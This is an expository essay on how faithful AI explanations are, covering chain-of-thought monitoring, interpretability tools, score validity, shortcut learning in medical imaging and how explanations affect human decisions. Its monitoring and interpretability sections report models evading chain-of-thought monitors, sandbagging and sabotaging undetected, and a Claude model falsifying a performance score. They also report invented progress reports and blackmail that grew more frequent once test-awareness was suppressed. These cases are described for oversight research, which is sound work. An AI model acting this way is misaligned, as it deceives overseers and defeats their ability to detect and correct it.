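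In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind build on this by distinguishing a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. They expect a reader to learn much more from the second kind. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so hint tests examine models on tasks where they least need to write out their reasoning. These tests may therefore underestimate how much a reader could learn from the chain of thought for a long and difficult task, such as breaking into a protected computer network.

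The argument implies that the text contains some of the necessary steps, but not that it contains the reason for taking them. A model could write out a long calculation of an applicant's debts while her place of birth influenced which threshold it applied at the end. Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. *Inc. Russia* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in which newer models increasingly solved hard problems without detailed intermediate steps.

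### Why finding a bad reason tells more than finding none

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications, and an auditor reads the chains of thought for 1,000 refusals. Place of birth influenced 100 of the refusals but appears as a reason in only 25 of those chains of thought, the same rate at which Claude disclosed hints. It also wrongly appears as a reason in 9 of the other 900.

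| What the text contains | Influenced by place of birth | Not influenced | Probability of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth as a reason | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| No such reason | 75 | 891 | 8% |

Before reading a text, the auditor should put the probability that place of birth influenced the refusal at 10%. If the text includes it as a reason, the probability rises to 74% (25 out of 34). If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 8% (75 out of 966). Texts that leave out place of birth are very common, even among the biased refusals, so they don't meet the condition that an explanation should distinguish between cases.

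She can also follow up a bad reason by giving the model the same application with a different place of birth and checking whether the refusal depended on it. If the text contains no bad reason, she has nothing in particular to check.

The imbalance depends on the disclosure rate. If the text disclosed the influence in 90 of the 100 cases, a text that did not mention it would lower the probability of influence from 10% to about 1%, and the auditor could reasonably rely on that text. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model discloses a given kind of influence before drawing conclusions from texts that do not mention it.

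Reading more texts can help the auditor find a bias that the model only sometimes discloses. If each biased refusal has an independent 25% chance of disclosing the bias, the auditor has a 94% chance of finding at least one disclosure among ten such refusals (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so a low disclosure rate is enough to expose a widespread fault. But disclosures may not be independent. In the study of open-weight models, the gap between thinking and answer depended heavily on the kind of hint. If a model never writes about place of birth, the auditor could read all 1,000 texts without finding a disclosure.

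### Monitorability in 2026

AI companies now monitor chains of thought mainly to catch models that do something harmful or unauthorised. The text doesn't have to be a complete explanation, as long as a reader would notice the problem. The reader is usually another model, because there is far too much text for people to read. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, defines monitorability in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

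In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026). The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that an OpenAI study in March 2026 found that reasoning models almost always failed to change their written reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI considered this a good sign because such a model could hardly disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

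Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed or carried out a sabotage task without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection in most of these tests, so they show what Astra can do when told to but provide little evidence of how often it would do so otherwise.

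OpenAI also states that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it more often acts as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Lower monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret. If each model misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 cases with Sol but only 40 with Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. OpenAI has other evidence for better alignment, including a new set of evaluations, so the improvement may well be real. But it cannot be inferred from the number of flags alone without knowing that the monitor's detection rate stayed the same.

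Part of the decline may come from the wish to save computing power, which *Inc. Russia* lists with model design and training methods among the causes OpenAI identified. A smaller model that writes a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a commercial reason to choose the model that writes less.

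OpenAI still treats monitorability as a core research goal, but it concluded from the Astra results that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, the automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's reasoning. If graders penalised bad reasons in the text, training could remove those reasons from the text but not from the model's behaviour. The text would then look harmless in every case, so auditors would learn nothing from it.

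In the same guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities emerge at each level. A safety case that relies on a monitor would have to include evidence of how much the monitor misses. By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced, and wrote that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

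*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports his proposal that developers agree on limits to training more capable models and stay within them until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

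### Evidence from inside the model

A successor might read the network's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method for this called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activity at a given layer into a list of words. Let h be the numbers that the network holds at some layer ℓ while processing a piece of text. The method first calculates

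J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h_final stands for the corresponding numbers at the last layer, for the same piece of text and for later ones. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ alters them. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions in a thousand sample texts, so that J captures what a pattern of activity generally does across texts. To read a given h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's ordinary last step, which converts h_final into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

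For example, the researchers gave the model Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" was on the list, although it appeared in neither the phrase nor the answer. To test whether the pattern for "spider" affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. This shows that, in this case, the pattern helped cause the answer rather than merely accompanying the computation.

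In another experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The network evidently used one representation to report the language and another to write in it, so its report could be wrong about the process producing its text.

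Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the patterns the lens can read make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. This suggests that the lens reads a part of the network that matters for deliberate reasoning but misses most of what well-practised skills require.

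Anthropic has applied the lens to cases from its own safety tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, discusses a conversation in which an automated auditor returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded the team that studies its models' internals. Claude's answer didn't mention the results and described invented research progress. At one point in the search results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it, though its answer didn't reveal this.

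In another case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score. While it typed the false values, the lens listed "manipulation". This makes an innocent misunderstanding of the task less likely, but a single word doesn't show how the model connected that concept with the others active at the time.

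Internal evidence can also change how people interpret a good test result. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. But the original result had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

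A harmless-looking list of words is weak evidence that a model's reasoning is harmless, as is a harmless-looking chain of thought. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might also become automatic and bypass the patterns that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring these patterns would be sufficient. Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own models, although Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability research team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

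OpenAI also uses internal activity in its routine monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers, small models that check the network's activity at every piece of text it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed for the activity it monitors. These classifiers give warnings rather than explanations, and people can judge them by counting the known problems they catch and the false alarms they raise.

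Outsiders have begun to examine such claims. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers' intentions. Apollo will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence.

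## What a faithful explanation does not show

An inaccurate explanation of a model is not a good reason to trust the model. But a person can read a true and complete explanation of a decision without learning what the model's score means, how the model decides other cases, or what happens to people when someone acts on the score.

### What the score means

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a hiring system that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job. The employer takes a low prediction as evidence of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Suppose the system is a scorecard that adds points for every year in the last job and subtracts points for a long commute. A rejected applicant who left her last job after a year and lives 50 kilometres away can check the whole calculation. The calculation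 faithfully explains her low score, but it does not show whether she is diligent.

The employer has applied a pattern among past employees to this applicant, attributed a personal quality to her, and treated that quality as a reason to reject her. Mukundan and colleagues argue that each of these steps needs its own evidence, even if the system predicts retention accurately. They distinguish three kinds of validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use of an output:

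- *Construct validity* concerns whether the output measures the property that the employer says it measures. How long people stay also depends on working conditions and on the other jobs open to them, so retention may be a poor measure of diligence.
- *Internal validity* concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship the employer asserts among the people it studied. Graduates of famous universities might get better ratings at work because earlier advantages led both to the degree and to good assignments. The ratings would then not show that these graduates are more diligent.
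- *External validity* concerns whether the conclusion carries over to the people and conditions for which the employer will use it. The employer has records only of people it hired, so the pattern may not hold for the kinds of applicants it used to turn away.

A true account of a model's coefficients can even encourage a wrong interpretation. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a university that predicts students' performance from a test score, X₁, and leaves out the quality of their schools, X₂. Suppose that one more point on the test adds one point to the grade among students from equally good schools, that one more point of school quality adds two, and that school quality is on average half a point higher for each extra point on the test. The slope that the university's model learns for test scores is then

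b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁) = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

The model adds two points to its prediction for each point on the test, so an explanation that reports this is faithful. But half of that increase comes from schooling. If the university takes a low prediction to mean a limited capacity to learn, it penalises students for having gone to poor schools.

Some scores have a clear meaning. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The disease has visible signs in the retina, and ophthalmologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so there is a medical reason to think that the score measures what it is supposed to. A clinic would still need further evidence before using the score to decide who gets treatment.

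### Why more records do not settle the meaning

The hiring company might hope to settle the question by collecting more data. Mukundan and colleagues explain why this fails if the data are of the same kind. Let o stand for everything the company records about a person, including how long she stayed, and z for whether she is diligent, which no record contains. The records reveal p(o), the frequency of each kind of record. To conclude anything about diligence, the company has to add a rule q(z | o), the probability that someone with record o is diligent or not. Together they give

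p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

For any record, the two probabilities in the rule add up to 1, so summing over the diligent and the undiligent gives p(o) whatever the rule. Every rule therefore fits the records perfectly, and it is impossible to tell from the records which one is true. Statisticians call such a rule non-identifiable.

For example, suppose 200 past employees had an application like the rejected woman's, and 140 of them left within a year. They may have left because they lacked diligence, or because they found work closer to home, with diligence equally common among those who left and those who stayed. Both accounts fit the figures. Another 20,000 records would give a more precise estimate of the share who leave, but would not help us decide between these accounts. Nor would an explanation of the scorecard, because the scorecard does the same sum in both cases.

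The argument assumes that nothing restricts the rule. The company could justify a restriction with other evidence, such as the reasons people gave for leaving or samples of their work, although Mukundan and colleagues point out that work samples need validation too. Or it could drop the claim about diligence and reject the applicant because she will probably leave soon. The company would then have to defend retention as a hiring criterion, but it would no longer depend on a quality it cannot observe. Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to present such evidence in a document called a Validity Case.

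An explanation can still be evidence against an interpretation. If most of the points the applicant lost were for her commute, the company can hardly claim that her score reflects a lack of diligence.

### What fifty sound explanations establish

The applicant's explanation covers only her own case. An auditor who wants to know about the other decisions could draw 50 of them at random and read an explanation of each. Suppose all 50 explanations are faithful and the reasoning in them is sound. Let p be the share of all the company's decisions that rest on bad reasoning. The chance that one random draw misses them is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

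(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 50 explanations the bound is about 5.8%, so a company that decides 10,000 applications a year could have reached up to about 580 of those decisions by bad reasoning. The true number may be zero. But if 1% of decisions rest on bad reasoning, the auditor still has a 61% chance of finding none of them among 50 explanations. To bring the bound down to 1%, she needs about 300 explanations, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

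The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose the auditor instead picks ten applications for each of five jobs, and the model reasons either well or badly about all applicants for the same job. She has effectively examined only five cases, and the bound rises to 45%. The calculation also assumes that she recognises bad reasoning every time she reads it. If she recognises it only half the time, the bound for 50 independent draws doubles to about 12%.

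If the company used an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, she could read how it makes every decision instead of checking a sample. She would still have to judge whether each part of the scorecard made sense.

### New cases and later harm

The bound applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays that one institution had collected up to February 2021. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first collection and 0.67 on patients from a second, which the same institution continued until January 2022. Faithful explanations of the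 earlier scores would have shown how the network arrived at them, but not how often its later scores would be right.

Someone who knows a model's full rule can work out its output for a new case, as the engineer could for the braking rule. But they can't tell from the rule alone whether that output will be correct, because that also depends on the world.

A faithful explanation of a model's output also doesn't show what people will do with that output. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Participants who could consult a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, and some didn't follow good advice. If a user leaves out her main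 symptom, a faithful explanation of the model's answer describes only how the model used the symptoms she reported.

An AI system can cause harm even if all its answers are correct. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with an ordinary GPT-4 interface. Those students did better than the control group during practice but worse once they had to work without it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the problem. The harm came from how the students used the answers, so a faithful explanation of how the model produced each answer would not have revealed it.

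### What doctors learned from a readable pneumonia model

Reading a model can still reveal a dangerous fault that an accuracy test misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. But another program, trained to find readable rules in the same kind of data, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

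The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death accurately summarized the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of asthma patients would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients does well in an accuracy test because the test patients also had intensive care. But a hospital using the model to decide whom to send home needs the 25% figure, which isn't in any record, so even a perfect explanation of the model could not supply it.

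Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule. Explaining it took the medical knowledge of the doctors on the project, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. They knew that hospitals treat patients with asthma as urgent cases, and thought these patients probably notice breathing problems sooner and seek help earlier. Without the doctors, the researchers might have accepted the rule as a surprising discovery or dismissed it as an error in the data.

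The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

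Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up 56 terms to produce a score. Most terms depend on a single feature, and a doctor can view each as a graph. Ten depend on a pair of features and are shown as heat maps. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It had learned the asthma pattern again, and the team could correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph.

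In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and intensive care explains them too. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the team to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had recorded all normal values as zero.

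The case is good evidence that a faithful explanation can reveal problems that a test on similar patients cannot, but weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe. If doctors redraw the graph for asthma, the new values come from their judgement rather than from data, and the paper reports no trial of an edited model on patients. The researchers also inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, but reported no test of this. Reading every term is practical only for a fairly small model. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, and they mostly explained its predictions for three patients.

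Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what people use the model for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment should keep it. The explanation is equally faithful for the insurer and the hospital, but only the insurer can rely on the score as it stands.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The asthma pattern was easy to state, but image classifiers often rely on patterns that are harder to describe. In shortcut learning, a model uses a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut still gets a high score.

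Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two institutions combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. On images from Indiana it was 0.815, though this figure is uncertain because they included only 39 pneumonia cases.

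The network probably did better on the combined images because it could tell the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

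To test this account, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two institutions. When it was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two institutions and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

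Heat maps showed that the network for recognising hospitals responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But other parts of the picture also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The team also found that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored pictures with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images. A heat map can point to a token, but it is much less helpful when a difference runs through the whole picture.

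Explanations were more useful in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like several published systems, their networks were trained on COVID-19 images collected from scientific papers and websites, and on images of patients without the disease from a single US hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the letters that mark the left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the picture. The researchers then swapped the side markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and had a larger effect than random patches of the same size.

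DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models. They have a good argument, because testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals, so if more men than women have the disease in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass. Zech and colleagues mention a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in new patients, who don't have a tube yet. Still, DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps only suggested which features to examine, and they needed the edited images to confirm that the networks used them. They also had reason to suspect a shortcut from the start, since the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources.

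### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect shortcuts they don't already suspect. They planted shortcuts in training images. In one data set, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag, so a network trained to estimate bone age learned to rely on the tag. They confirmed this by adding the tag to other images and seeing the network's answer change. For comparison, they also trained networks that ignored the tag.

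Saliency maps of the faulty network usually marked the tag when an image contained it. An engineer who looked only at images without the tag would get no hint of what was wrong. The maps also often marked the tag when the network ignored it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model. All the attribution methods had difficulty with another planted shortcut, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

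The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a shortcut. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning |
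|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep a bad model out of hospitals. But the explanations did make people more hesitant about the faulty model, and with two of the three methods, participants gave the sound model a higher median rating. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the method based on named concepts, which requires the user to name the concept to test.

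*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method also compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. A hospital engineer usually has only one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with, so even a clear difference may be hard to use in practice.

Newer methods search for shortcuts automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that collects the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has language models describe them, and looks for descriptions that recur. The researchers found a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. Nobody could have learned this from one explanation, because laughter and applause often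 occur together. The researchers chose data with known false correlations, and the method may work less well on ordinary recordings.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether classifiers rely on patterns found in the data. A language model proposes simple patterns in a set of texts, and a program keeps those that correlate with a particular answer. Another language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts. They tested two classifiers that judge, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts another. Of ten patterns that predicted an answer in the data, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six. When judging whether reviews were positive, the classifiers relied on none of the patterns found. So a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it.

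*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check X-ray collections before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. The researchers built networks that could respond only to a particular property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. In a public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, these properties alone helped separate patients with the disease from those without it. The researchers found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

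Building the explanation into the model doesn't remove the problem either. Some text classifiers use one network to select a few parts of the text and another to decide from those parts alone, so the decision is certain to be based on what was selected. But *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) found that such models can create false correlations even if the data contain none. For example, the first network might select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The second network could then learn to classify the reviews correctly from the punctuation, and the explanation would be faithful but useless to a reader who wants to know what was good about the product.

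Adebayo and colleagues stress that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the field. Anyone can see that punctuation is a bad reason for calling a review positive, but asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia. If a search for shortcuts reported that a pneumonia model relies on a history of asthma, and editing patients' records confirmed it, the hospital would still need someone who knew how doctors had treated those patients to judge whether the feature is spurious.

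## How people's decisions change when they see explanations

The doctors who caught the asthma pattern were checking a model before anyone used it and had time to ask what each term meant. A loan officer or a hospital doctor usually sees an explanation while working on a case, and may have only minutes to decide whether to follow the system's advice. A useful explanation should lead them to accept more of the system's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones. Researchers can test this by showing some people the outputs with explanations and others the outputs alone, then comparing their decisions.

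### Four ways to measure the effect

Experiments on how explanations affect people's decisions differ in what they measure. *Stated trust* is what people report in a questionnaire. *Acceptance* is how often their final decision agrees with the AI's advice. *Joint accuracy* is how often the final decision is right when a person and an AI work together. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

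Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the advice and is no more likely to accept it when it is right. When she rejects advice, she does the opposite, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision.

| Explanation | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
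|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Persuasive but not discriminating | 68 | 17 | 71 |
| Discriminating | 72 | 8 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises her acceptance rate from 70% to 85% for correct and incorrect advice alike. She accepts more correct advice, but also 17 errors instead of 14. Her final decisions still improve, from 62 right to 71, because the AI is usually right and she now follows it more often. But she is no better at telling good advice from bad. The advice she accepts is right 80% of the time with or without the explanation, the same rate as the AI's advice overall. She would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting all the advice.

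A discriminating explanation leads the user to accept more of the AI's correct outputs and fewer of its errors. She does better than the AI alone only with this kind of explanation. But an experimenter who counted how often the user accepted advice would prefer the persuasive explanation, because the user accepts 85 pieces of advice with it and 80 with the discriminating one.

### What people report about their trust

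Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mainly on systems other than generative AI. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0.2 means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). This is weak by the scale they use in the paper, although they call it moderate in the abstract. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular system.

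Even a strong correlation would not show that people trusted the right systems, because it would still be positive if explanations raised trust in good and bad models equally. A correlation alone also does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. The meta-analysis therefore offers little evidence about whether trust is warranted, which depends on what the system can do.

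People's reports can also differ from their behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert asked people to judge whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then to judge them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier's accuracy was 97%, 76% or 3%. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the classifier, and others saw highlights on four random words.

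Among the 286 participants with valid data, the classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than the explanations did. No explanation made people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. With the best classifier, the average trust score was 3.0 without explanations and 2.7 with either kind of highlight. Yet people who saw the faithful highlights gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no highlights. But the best classifier made so few mistakes that each person had little more than one chance to follow it into an error, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their results on behaviour ambiguous.

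### Whether people and AI decide better together

Many early experiments found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in eight of these studies, including one on loan defaults, the AI alone did better than people who had its help. In a test with deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more would therefore have improved their results, as the persuasive explanation does for the loan officer.

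Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and around 100 people completed each version of each task. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) that require logical reasoning. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. No available method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong options.

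All participants with AI help saw how confident the AI was in each answer, and some also saw explanations. The researchers paid a bonus for high accuracy, and for the reviews nobody could earn it just by following the AI. For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People with AI help were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights as explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other tasks, too, people with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations brought no significant further gain.

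This similar average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT result is easy to understand because the researchers had written a plausible argument for every option, so a reader who found the argument convincing had learned very little about whether the answer was correct.

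Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better if they saw highlights than if they saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, since suspecting a mistake isn't enough for people who can't work out the right answer.

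### Noticing when a model is badly wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's large errors more easily when they can see its whole rule. The researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses, then ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Since the predictions were the same across conditions for nearly all the apartments, any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

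In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model understood it well enough to be the best at predicting its estimate for a new apartment. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, though following it would have improved their own estimates.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes its prediction far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

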